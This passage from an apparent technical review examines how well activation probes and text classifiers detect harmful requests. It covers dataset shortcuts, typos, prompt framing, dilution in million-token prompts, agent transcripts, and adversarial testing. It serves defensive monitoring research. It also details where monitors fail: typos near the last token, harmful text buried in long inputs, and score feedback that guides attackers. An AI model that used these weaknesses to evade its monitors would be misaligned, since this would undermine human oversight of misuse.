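A developer trains a probe on a set of labelled requests, then runs it on whatever users send. Real traffic can differ from the training set in at least six ways, each a distribution shift.

| | Typical curated set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Source | a few public collections | many products and kinds of user |
| Style | complete, self-contained instructions | fragments, pasted text, follow-up questions |
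| Length | a sentence or two | anything up to a whole codebase |
| Language | mostly English | many languages, sometimes mixed |
| Typing | clean | typos and missing punctuation |
| Share of harmful requests | about half | perhaps one in 10,000 |

A change in the share of harmful requests is the easiest shift to correct for. If half the training examples are harmful, a well-calibrated score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that a request is harmful. If only one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the correct odds are 99 × 1/9,999, which is a probability of about 1%. The correction lowers every logit by the same amount (9.2), so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, and the developer only has to choose a higher threshold.

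The other five shifts change the activations themselves, so they can also change the ranking. Very long inputs cause additional problems. There is little evidence on the effect of language. Bricken and colleagues tested translated prompts together with encoded ones, so their results don't separate the effect of translation from that of encoding.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Suppose a developer takes every harmful example from a collection of jailbreaks and every harmless one from an archive of office emails. A probe that detected only email greetings could classify all of them correctly, and it would do just as well on test examples from the same two sources. On real traffic, it would flag every request without a greeting. The greeting is a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because it indicates which dataset an example came from.

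Combining many datasets doesn't solve this if most of them contain only one label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious examples include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email). After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely benign.

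Based on the dataset sizes and proportions that Fomin lists, a classifier using only the dataset each example came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.97 if it scored each example by the share of malicious examples in that dataset. Guessing the more common label in each dataset would be right about 90% of the time. The datasets are also easy to recognise from activations at the probe's layer. A linear classifier trained on these activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time.

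### Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

This calculation shows only that a probe could do well by using shortcuts. To find out how much a probe depends on familiar datasets, Fomin trained it on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. In ordinary cross-validation, by contrast, the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples.

| Monitored model | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, held-out datasets |
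|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four held-out figures are below the 0.97 that dataset identity alone would give on familiar data. They may be slightly too low, because each combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose offsets may differ.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe classified 99.6% of Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, as harmless. It detected 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Results on one dataset can vary greatly between models. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in tool outputs, the Llama probe detected 99% of attacks, while the probe for the smaller Qwen model detected none.

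In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a much narrower range of training data. They trained each classifier on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with at most 500 examples from each. On new examples from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for all seven models tested, which had 4 to 72 billion parameters. On other datasets, they report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points.

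This range covers both harmless and harmful requests, which their detailed results report separately. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless Dolly requests and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. With Llama 3.1 70B, one probe correctly labeled 95% of Dolly requests harmless but detected only 0.4% of AdvBench requests, so it had little advantage over a rule that labels everything harmless.

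With Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin detected 91% of AdvBench by training on 16 datasets, while the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single pair of datasets detected 15% and 42%. Variety in the training data therefore seems to help a lot, though the two studies also used different numbers of examples and different kinds of classifier. The gap was smaller on HarmBench, where Fomin detected 43% and Wang and colleagues detected 8% and 29%.

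Text classifiers' detection rates can also vary across datasets. Fomin compared the held-out Llama probe (3.7% false positive rate) with Llama Guard (3.0%). Llama Guard detected 97% of plainly harmful requests but 29% of jailbreaks, while the probe detected 65% and 60%. ProtectAI's Guard v2, a text classifier trained for prompt injections, detected none of the plainly harmful requests.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

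Wang and colleagues then ran controlled experiments to find out what their probes had learned. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions.

| Test requests | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original requests | 99–100% |
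| Harmless rewrites in the original phrasing | 8–37% |
| The same rewrites, paraphrased | 83–100% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites, and most of these false positives disappeared when the phrasing changed. This is good evidence that the probes relied heavily on patterns in the wording of the harmful requests. Certain words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

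A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. Wording is therefore enough to separate the datasets, but this does not show that the probes used the same wording. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models can apparently recognise harmful requests even when the probes fail to, although the researchers ran this test on the original datasets and not on the rewrites.

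The researchers argue that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because logistic regression, a small neural network and activations from other layers all gave similar results. That conclusion goes too far, because they varied the classifier and the layer but never added hard negatives, which are harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, to the training data. Hard negatives might have taught the probe to distinguish requests about bombs from similarly worded requests about bread. The researchers also paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would still flag a paraphrased harmful request.

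### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

If shortcuts were a few identifiable features, a developer could delete them. Fomin looked for them in a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features by retraining it with each dataset left out in turn. For each feature j, the retention score is:

rⱼ = the smallest value of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

The minimum is over all datasets i. A score near 1 means the feature's weight doesn't depend on any single dataset. If removing one dataset cuts the weight from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is at most 0.125, and the feature is probably a shortcut. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama counted as shortcuts, as did 22 of 50 in Gemma. In Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts and a cutoff of 0.7 would give 28.

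Deleting the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on unfamiliar datasets.

Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Held-out performance fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. So the directions that identify datasets also seem to carry some information about harm. The effect varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one set of prompt injections and a loss of 34 on another.

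Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and adversarial training, which penalizes a classifier for using information that reveals which dataset an example came from. None improved held-out performance by more than 0.7 points. Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

### Typing errors

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a typo can change a model's activations a great deal, even when it barely matters to a reader. The study replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard in text given to three open models. At the altered token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. For comparison, the final activations of two different requests to Llama 3.1 8B were about 35 degrees apart. The effect fell to less than 15% of its original size about ten tokens after the typo.

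Typos near the end of a message are a problem for probes that read only the last token. In one example, changing "France" to "Crance" in a question about the country's capital turned the final activation by 44 degrees, although Llama identified the typo and answered "Paris".

David and colleagues trained a last-token linear probe for Llama on 29 datasets, then altered the test messages with typos, wrong capitals and changed punctuation. They made an average of 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end of the message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

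A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 percentage points in detection rate, about as much as the linear probe, so a more complex classifier didn't help. Reading more tokens helped, although the choice of aggregation rule mattered when typos were frequent. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| Probe | Typing errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
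| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |

If typos alter the activations of only a few tokens, averaging over all tokens dilutes their effect. But if half the words contain typos, the average still includes all the altered activations, while an attention probe can give those tokens less weight.

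A developer can also keep the last-token probe and change its training or its input. Adding typos to the training data reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens reduced it to 0.6, because the probe then reads a token further from the typos. The system discards the extra tokens before the model writes its response, so the user's conversation doesn't change. The text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

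David and colleagues cite research suggesting that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical errors. But they don't claim that their combination of errors is typical of any group of users, and they intend a typo in every second word as a stress test. They tested detection on only one model.

The same study shows that unfamiliar datasets are a much bigger problem. When the researchers held out whole datasets, the probe detected only 39% of malicious examples at a 1% false positive rate, even without added typing errors. This figure is an average over seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign examples. The researchers reset the threshold for each dataset, so the low average reflects poor ranking and not just a badly placed threshold. Training and testing the probe with the appended text raised the detection rate to 47%.

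### Asking the model to classify the request

The appended text can also be an instruction, like the question about biological information that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested which part of such an instruction helps on unfamiliar datasets. One version told the model to begin its response by labelling the input "malicious" or "benign". Another used the labels "A" and "B" without defining them. Other versions stated an unrelated fact or told the model to read the message carefully.

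The researchers trained linear probes on the last token of each version and held out one dataset at a time. Nine of their 13 datasets contained malicious examples. The table gives the average detection rate over those nine, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Monitored model | No added text | Labels "A" and "B" | Labels "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
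| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

The meaning of the labels had little effect on AUROC. In Llama, meaningless labels raised it by 3.6 points and meaningful ones by 3.8. David and Fomin conclude that the overall ranking improves because the model is asked to classify at all. But at a 1% false positive rate, meaningless labels made the Llama probe worse while meaningful ones made it much better, so meaningful labels are clearly the better choice for monitoring.

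Even with this remedy, the probes miss many malicious examples. With the meaningful labels, the Llama probe detected 94% of AdvBench but only 45% of HarmBench. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to get a model to reveal a password, the Gemma probe detected 4%. The Qwen probe detected 15% of Mosscap without added text but only 0.5% with it. The best average detection rate in the table is about 50%.

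Neutral text also affects detection inconsistently. Telling Llama to read the message carefully lowered average detection by 9 points, whereas the neutral text that David and colleagues appended had raised it by 8 points on held-out datasets. Both studies used the same Llama model but different datasets and wording. A developer would need to test the exact text on held-out data before relying on it.

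Probes that combine many tokens benefited too, with AUROC rising in 22 of 24 combinations of model, layer and aggregation rule. But David and Fomin tested only single-turn, chat-style inputs, not the long exchanges, records of tool use, tables and code that are common in real traffic.

### How Google separated its data

Kramár and colleagues built some of these shifts into the data for their hacking probes. They trained on ordinary requests from one Google product and used requests from a different product for validation and testing. They also excluded coding requests from the ordinary validation data and used only coding requests in the corresponding test set.

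| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | one product | another product, no coding | another product, coding only |
| Harmless security requests | yes | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Published jailbreaks | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one of the three splits. The researchers chose thresholds on the validation data, so they couldn't tune them to the kind of traffic in the test data. A threshold that worked only for casual chat, for example, would cause false positives on the coding requests.

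The short hard negatives that cybersecurity experts selected include questions about how a past breach happened, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training platforms. These address the weakness in the training data that Wang and colleagues used, because hacking vocabulary now appears in both harmful and benign examples.

The final weights of a probe with a small neural network can depend on its random starting point, or seed. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across the designs, and by 0.3 points for the median design.

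The choice of architecture had a larger effect. Comparing median seeds, the researchers report a weighted error of 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. This difference of 3.9 points is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, or about five times the average gain. (An appendix gives 2.7% for the best design, which would make the difference slightly smaller.)

The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of architecture, because the linear probe was poorly tuned. On a set of public classification tasks, the same linear training method had a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues think this is because they had tuned their training settings for much larger probes.

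The seed results also show that performance on one distribution is an imperfect guide to performance on another. Choosing the seed with the lowest test error for each design would have gained about 2.1 points on average, compared with 0.8 from choosing by validation data. Some of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 100 test results favors seeds that did well by chance. But for one design, the seed that did best in validation did slightly worse than the median seed in the test.

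### Testing a probe before deployment

To justify deploying a probe, a developer should first report its detection rate on each held-out dataset, at the false positive rate the service can tolerate. An average could hide a failure like the 4% on Mosscap. Datasets with both harmful and harmless examples are the most informative, because a probe can't infer the label by recognising the dataset. The developer should also calculate the score that dataset identity alone would give. If that score is 0.97, a probe's 0.99 on familiar data is weak evidence that it detects harm.

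The developer can then use controlled edits to test one shift at a time. A probe should stop flagging a request when an edit makes it harmless, and it should keep flagging a harmful request after a paraphrase, a translation or a few typos. The developer should run the same tests on any text classifier they are considering, since text classifiers can also fail on unfamiliar data.

Held-out datasets are still only a substitute for real traffic. Fomin points out that they make a probe look too reliable if researchers collected them all in similar ways, and that unrepresentative datasets can make a probe look either better or worse than it is. The developer therefore also needs a shadow deployment on live traffic, like Anthropic's in December 2025.

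A live trial can measure false positives well if the sample is large enough, because people can review the requests that the probe flags. Kramár and colleagues tested on about 33,000 ordinary short requests. If a probe's actual false positive rate were 0.1%, it would flag about 33 of them, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.13%. If the rate were 0.01%, the probe would flag only about three, and the estimate would be very uncertain. The developer should also calculate separate rates for each product, language and range of lengths, because the rate can be high for a small group of users even when it is low overall.

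As in a cascade, misses are much harder to measure, and a random sample that contains none still leaves a wide range of possible miss rates. Suppose a trial covers a million requests, and reviewers confirm that 90 of the flagged ones are harmful. They also read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests and find none harmful. By a standard statistical rule, if a random sample of n requests contains no harmful ones, the true harmful share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.03%, or up to 300 missed requests in a million. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 23% (90 out of 390) to 100%. To show that the probe missed no more than ten, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 unflagged requests without finding a harmful one.

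Reviewing more of the requests that score just below the threshold would find some misses with less work. But it would overlook harmful requests with very low scores, which are the probe's worst failures. Reviewers can also mislabel requests because they don't know what the user intends to do with the answer.

Developers therefore usually measure detection on attacks they already know to be harmful. In Google's study, Kramár and colleagues took only harmless examples from real user traffic, and used attacks that were written by experts, generated by models or adapted from published jailbreaks. They report no results from the live deployment. Developers can also test the monitoring as a whole by sending known attacks through the live system. But the miss rate applies only to attacks like those, and developers shouldn't present it as the share of real misuse that gets through.

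## Long contexts

Users of coding assistants sometimes paste in a whole codebase, and an agent can build up tens of thousands of tokens of commands and results. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up 0.02% of a prompt that long, so the aggregation rule largely determines whether a probe can detect it.

### Dilution and accumulated false alarms

Suppose a prompt has a million tokens, of which 200 belong to a harmful request and have a logit of +6. The rest are harmless and have a logit of −4. The mean is:

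(200 × 6 + 999,800 × (−4)) / 1,000,000 = −3.998

The probe misses the request. At a threshold of zero, 200 tokens at +6 can offset only 300 tokens at −4, so the probe would miss the same request in any prompt longer than 500 tokens. Lowering the threshold for long prompts wouldn't help, because the harmful request raises the mean by only 0.002, and two harmless codebases could easily differ by more than that.

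An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but it needs a larger gap in attention scores as the prompt grows. If Δ is the attention score of a harmful token minus that of a harmless one, each harmful token gets exp(Δ) times as much weight as a harmless one. In a 1,000-token prompt with the same 200 harmful tokens, the result is positive if Δ is above about 1. In the million-token prompt, Δ has to be above 8.1. Training on short prompts does little to make a probe learn such a large gap.

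A maximum avoids dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each position has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a million positions is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

If a probe's false alarm rate is one in a million per position, a 1,000-token prompt has only a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, so a test on short prompts wouldn't reveal that false alarms are much more likely on long ones. Keeping the chance at 0.1% for a million-token prompt would require a rate of one in a billion per position.

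In practice, the positions aren't independent. False alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring activations reflect much of the same text, and a codebase may repeat the same function name or comment hundreds of times. If false alarms came in runs of ten, with the same average number per prompt, only about 9.5% of prompts would contain any. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the positions depend on each other. If each of n positions has a false alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole input lies between p and the smaller of 1 and np. In this example, the range is one in a million to 100%, so a developer has to measure the rate on long inputs.

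### Google's designs for long inputs

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that would work on long prompts after training only on short ones. Each of their designs first passes every activation x through a small neural network with two layers of width 100, which produces a shorter vector y. The designs differ in how they combine these vectors.

MultiMax replaces the attention-weighted average with a maximum for each head:

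score = max(v₁ · y) + max(v₂ · y) + … + max(v_H · y)

Each maximum covers all tokens in the prompt, and each v is a learned list of weights. Suppose one head responds to requests for action, and its highest value is 1.5, at "Write". Another responds to attack tools, and its highest value is 4, at "ransomware". The total is 5.5, and adding harmless text can't reduce it. Real heads may not have such clear meanings.

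A weakness of this rule is that the heads can take their maxima from unrelated places. A codebase with "write" in one file and a comment about ransomware in another could get the same 5.5. Adding heads also increases the chance of a high value.

The second design, which became the selected probe in the earlier comparisons, moves a window of w tokens along the prompt and takes the attention-weighted average within each window. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is:

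v̄ₜ = (the sum of exp(sⱼ)vⱼ over the window) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the window)

score = the largest v̄ₜ

Here s is a token's attention score and v is its value, as in an ordinary attention probe, except that both come from y. By default, Kramár and colleagues use ten heads and windows of ten tokens. McKenzie and colleagues had already used the maximum of plain rolling means, and Kramár and colleagues added the attention weights.

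For the earlier request, "Hello there. Write ransomware for me.", the attention-weighted average over the whole request is 1.81. With a three-token window, the rolling score is the highest window average, which is 3.21 and comes from "ransomware for me". Adding a million tokens with an attention score of 0 and a value of −3 lowers the average over the whole prompt to almost exactly −3, while the rolling score stays at 3.21.

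Attention weights can undo some of a window's protection against isolated spikes. Consider a window of ten tokens in which one has a value of 8 and the rest have −1. The average is −0.1 with equal weights, but 3.1 if the spike's attention score is 2 higher than the others'. The probe has to learn not to give such tokens extra weight.

### Automated search with AlphaEvolve

Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. It started from an attention probe and generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The best design had about half the starting probe's error on the measure used in the search. The gain was smaller in the main tests, partly because some designs had scored well in the search thanks to lucky random seeds.

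An early program from the search was a version of MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final program adds a gate to each head:

uₜ = (p · yₜ) × ln(1 + exp(g · yₜ))

The lists p and g are learned. The second factor is always positive, so it can amplify or suppress a token's value but can't change its sign. For example, if p · y is 2, a gate input of 3 gives 6.1 and a gate input of −3 gives 0.1. Unlike an attention weight, a gate depends only on its own token, so adding more tokens doesn't shrink it.

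For each head, the program then takes the highest value of u and the lowest value with its sign reversed. The final score is a learned weighted sum of these numbers. The lowest values let the probe use a strong signal in the opposite direction, which the maximum alone would miss.

AlphaEvolve's search trained each candidate on short prompts but judged it partly on long ones. It multiplied several error rates by fixed weights and scored the candidate by the largest product. The weight was 40 for false positives on long prompts and 4 for missed long attacks. The results are therefore weaker evidence that a design can handle long inputs without having seen any. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the final design also did well on another model and other data. However, that data came from ordinary public classification tasks, which did not include million-token prompts.

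### Results on prompts of about 900,000 tokens

To build the test prompts, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini name GitHub repositories related to a request, then combined the request with code from those repositories. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and used coding requests from real traffic. The harmful ones used hacking requests, placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers trained all the probes in the table only on short prompts, except the one marked otherwise, and chose every probe's threshold using short prompts.

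| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve, early program | 7.79% | 1.11% |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
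| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The probes showed both failures from the arithmetic. The mean linear probe missed nearly every attack. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the attacks but flagged about one in seven harmless prompts, compared with one in a hundred ordinary short prompts.

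In the table, the attention probe misses attacks in long prompts but flags no harmless ones. This fits the paper's explanation that MultiMax prevents dilution, but contradicts a passage that attributes the probe's trouble to "overtriggering" on long contexts, which would mean too many false positives. Because the probe had no false positives on long prompts, a lower threshold for them might recover some of the missed attacks, though the published rates don't show how many.

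The rolling attention probe has a much better balance of errors than the older designs. It seems comparable to Flash, but the test produced too few errors to rank the two reliably. The percentages match a set of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts, on which the selected probe would have missed 7 attacks and flagged 10 harmless prompts, while Flash would have missed 14 and flagged 6.

The balance between false alarms and missed attacks also depends heavily on the threshold. In an alternative analysis, the researchers gave misses a fifth of their usual weight, which favours stricter thresholds. The selected probe then flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts and missed 9.96% of long attacks. The final AlphaEvolve program flagged 0.25% and missed 30.30%, over six times its miss rate under the usual weighting.

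How a probe is trained matters as much as the rule it uses afterwards. A probe trained with ordinary attention and switched to MultiMax only for testing flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. This is probably because ordinary attention can give a token a very small weight, so training does little to correct an extremely high value for that token. MultiMax ignores the attention weights and picks up that value. A 20-head probe trained with MultiMax flagged even more of the harmless long prompts, 82.14%, though it flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short prompts.

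False positives on long prompts also raise the cost of a cascade. If 1% of requests have a million tokens and the rest have 1,000, the long requests contain 91% of all tokens. The second classifier's cost then depends mainly on how many long requests the probe escalates.

### Why training on long prompts is expensive

The attention probe failed because of its training data, not its design. After training on long prompts, the same kind of probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts. Its weighted error across all tests was 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's 2.64% and the final AlphaEvolve program's 2.53%. Its long-prompt percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of the 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts, so it may have been tested on a slightly different set.

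Training on long prompts is expensive because of the work of moving activations. Kramár and colleagues normally load the activations for all their training examples into the processors' memory once, then use the full set for each of 1,000 updates. If the activation for each token has 4,096 two-byte numbers, a million-token prompt takes up 8.2 gigabytes for a single layer. The 3,175 short training examples, at 1,000 tokens each, would take up about 26 gigabytes, about as much as three long prompts. With long prompts in the training set, the system has to keep swapping activations between the main memory and the processors, and train on smaller batches. The researchers wrote a custom loading system that used the processors about five times more efficiently, but training still cost 22 times as much as on short prompts.

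Using 22 times the compute may be acceptable for a single final probe, which needs little compute to begin with, but it is a bigger obstacle for a team that trains 100 seeds of every design or runs an automated search over thousands of designs. A developer could therefore search with short prompts and train only the chosen design on long ones. The windowed design performs almost as well as the ordinary attention probe on short text, with a median AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.983 on the public classification tasks.

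### How realistic the test prompts are

In every long attack, the harmful request was inserted in one piece, which suits a probe that looks for a few suspicious tokens close together. *Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression for Long-Horizon Agent Safety* (2026) describes harder patterns in records of agents' work. The evidence can be sparse, appear late, or consist of separate steps that are harmful only in combination. A probe with a ten-token window could miss the last pattern, although each activation also reflects earlier text.

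The harmless prompts may also have been too easy. They paired ordinary coding requests with related repositories, so they weren't the long equivalent of the short hard negatives. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless security requests. A security company's codebase might contain thousands of passages that resemble such requests, and each could cause a false alarm.

The results also cover only hacking requests and one monitored model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's published tests don't fill this gap. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues limited their recorded exchanges to 20,000 tokens, about 2% of the length Google tested. Their shadow deployment covered real traffic, but its overall refusal rate doesn't show how refusals vary with length.

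### Dilution in text classifiers

Text classifiers can also miss a harmful passage in a long input, as Flash Lite's 55% miss rate suggests. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested this on 15 configurations of text classifiers by placing harmful examples in harmless Wikipedia text and increasing the total length from about 250 to 33,000 words. The average detection rate fell by 50 percentage points, while accuracy on harmless examples barely changed. Detection fell from 66% to 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the most robust classifier.

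Chen and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. When they filled the input with copies of the harmful example instead of harmless text, average detection fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% in the main test. Most of the loss therefore comes from the harmless text, though length also has some effect. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found the same pattern with Llama 3, which became worse at picking out a fixed number of harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

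Chen and colleagues traced the problem to attention inside six of the classifiers. These classifiers use the activation at the last token to classify the input. As the input grew, the share of attention from that token to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5, and the logits shifted towards "safe". A last-token probe probably has the same weakness, since it also depends on the monitored model to move information about the harmful passage to the last token. A probe that scores every token can use the activations at the harmful passage directly.

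Results from another task give this some support. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained probes to detect false statements in long answers. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, taking the maximum score across tokens beat probes that read one fixed position by 7 to 22 points of AUROC. On one model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points at 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024. But on the largest model tested, other ways of combining token scores did almost as well. The answers were also very short compared with a codebase.

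Splitting the input into chunks and classifying each one also reduces dilution. Chen and colleagues report that chunking improved the average result of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks when they adjusted the settings to the input's length. Like a rolling window, chunking creates more chances for a false positive.

A cascade could combine the two methods by sending the text classifier only the passage around the rolling probe's highest score. When Chen and colleagues showed classifiers only the harmful passage, detection rose from 48% to 70%. But the probe would sometimes select the wrong passage, and the text classifier might need the rest of the prompt to judge whether the request was legitimate.

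### Agent transcripts

An agent's transcript can become long without the user pasting in anything. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) recorded coding agents whose transcripts had a median length of 36,000 tokens, well above the 20,000-token limit in Anthropic's tests. The study used probes to predict properties of the program being written, not misuse. The probes detected a real signal, so activations can remain informative at this length. But these probes didn't have to find one harmful passage among thousands of harmless ones, as a misuse probe might.

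Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, come closer to harm detection by training linear probes to judge whether complete agent transcripts were unsafe, because of either harmful content or tool misuse. Each probe read either the last token or the mean over all tokens, the two choices most exposed to dilution. On six benchmarks, a probe on Qwen3-4B had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 80.7%, compared with 62.3% for the best text classifier. When Jiao and Anderson held each benchmark out of training, the probe's average dropped to 62.6% and the text classifier's was 61.1%. Most of the probe's lead therefore depended on training on data from the same benchmarks. The averages also don't separate long transcripts from short ones, so they are only indirect evidence about length.

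A monitor can also score an agent once per step. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) does this for command-line agents, reading the last token's activation at each step. This leaves far fewer chances for a false alarm than scoring every token. If a 36,000-token transcript has 72 steps and each score has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole transcript is about 7%. Scoring every token with the same false-alarm rate per score would make a false alarm almost certain. However, one activation per step has to reflect everything important in that step, which could be difficult if the step includes a long file.

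Whatever the scoring rule, a developer should count false alarms per task. Gao tested this by using probes to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in its tool results. The agent made ten attempts at each task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. At a 10% limit, the study's main probe had false alarms on 18.7% of tasks. Gao had set the threshold using whole tasks, so the excess came from a difference between the calibration and test tasks, not from failing to account for repeated attempts. The test covered only one attack and four groups of tasks, and the probes targeted planted instructions rather than misuse by the user.

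Setting a strict threshold with Gao's method also requires many harmless tasks. To be 95% confident that false alarms affect at most 5% of tasks, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks. A second test, with a web-browsing agent, had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it. For a limit of 0.1%, the same formula gives about 3,000 tasks. A million-token transcript counts as one task, however many token scores it contains, so Google's 812 harmless long prompts would be too few for the 0.1% limit.

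## Adversarial prompts

An attacker looks for prompts that a probe will miss, and can discard every attempt that fails. A miss rate on adversarial prompts therefore means little unless the reader knows who wrote the prompts and what the writers could learn from earlier attempts.

### Three kinds of test

People often confuse three ways of testing a classifier against attackers.

| Test | Source of the prompts | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
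|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known jailbreaks | researchers choose them before the test | the classifier catches these techniques | new techniques |
| Automated attacker | a program or language model writes new ones | the classifier resists this attacker | stronger attackers |
| People attacking the live system | participants revise them after each failure | these people found it hard to break in the time they had | people with more skill, time or better tools |

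A fixed set of prompts is easy to reuse and good for comparisons, because every classifier gets the same prompts. The automated test by Sharma and colleagues used a fixed set of 10,000 synthetic prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded. But a 4.4% success rate could come from many techniques that each work occasionally or from a single technique that works on almost every question, and the single technique would be far more dangerous. Anthropic reports that participants in a bounty programme for those first classifiers found one jailbreak that worked across many questions.

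*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) defines an attack as adaptive only if it exploits knowledge of the monitor. Someone who rewords a request until the model stops refusing, without considering the monitor, is adapting only to the model, so the attack is not adaptive in this sense.

### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of evading a probe depends heavily on what each attempt reveals.

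| Attacker's access | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Knows the type of monitor but can't query it | nothing about how the deployed probe scores a prompt |
| Sees whether the system blocked the request | which side of the threshold the score fell on |
| Sees the score | how far the score was from the threshold |
| Has the probe's weights and the model's activations | how the score depends on every part of the prompt |

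Suppose a probe blocks requests that score above 0.5, and three successive versions of a prompt score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.78. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the changes are working, but one who sees only that all three requests were blocked can't tell whether the changes helped.

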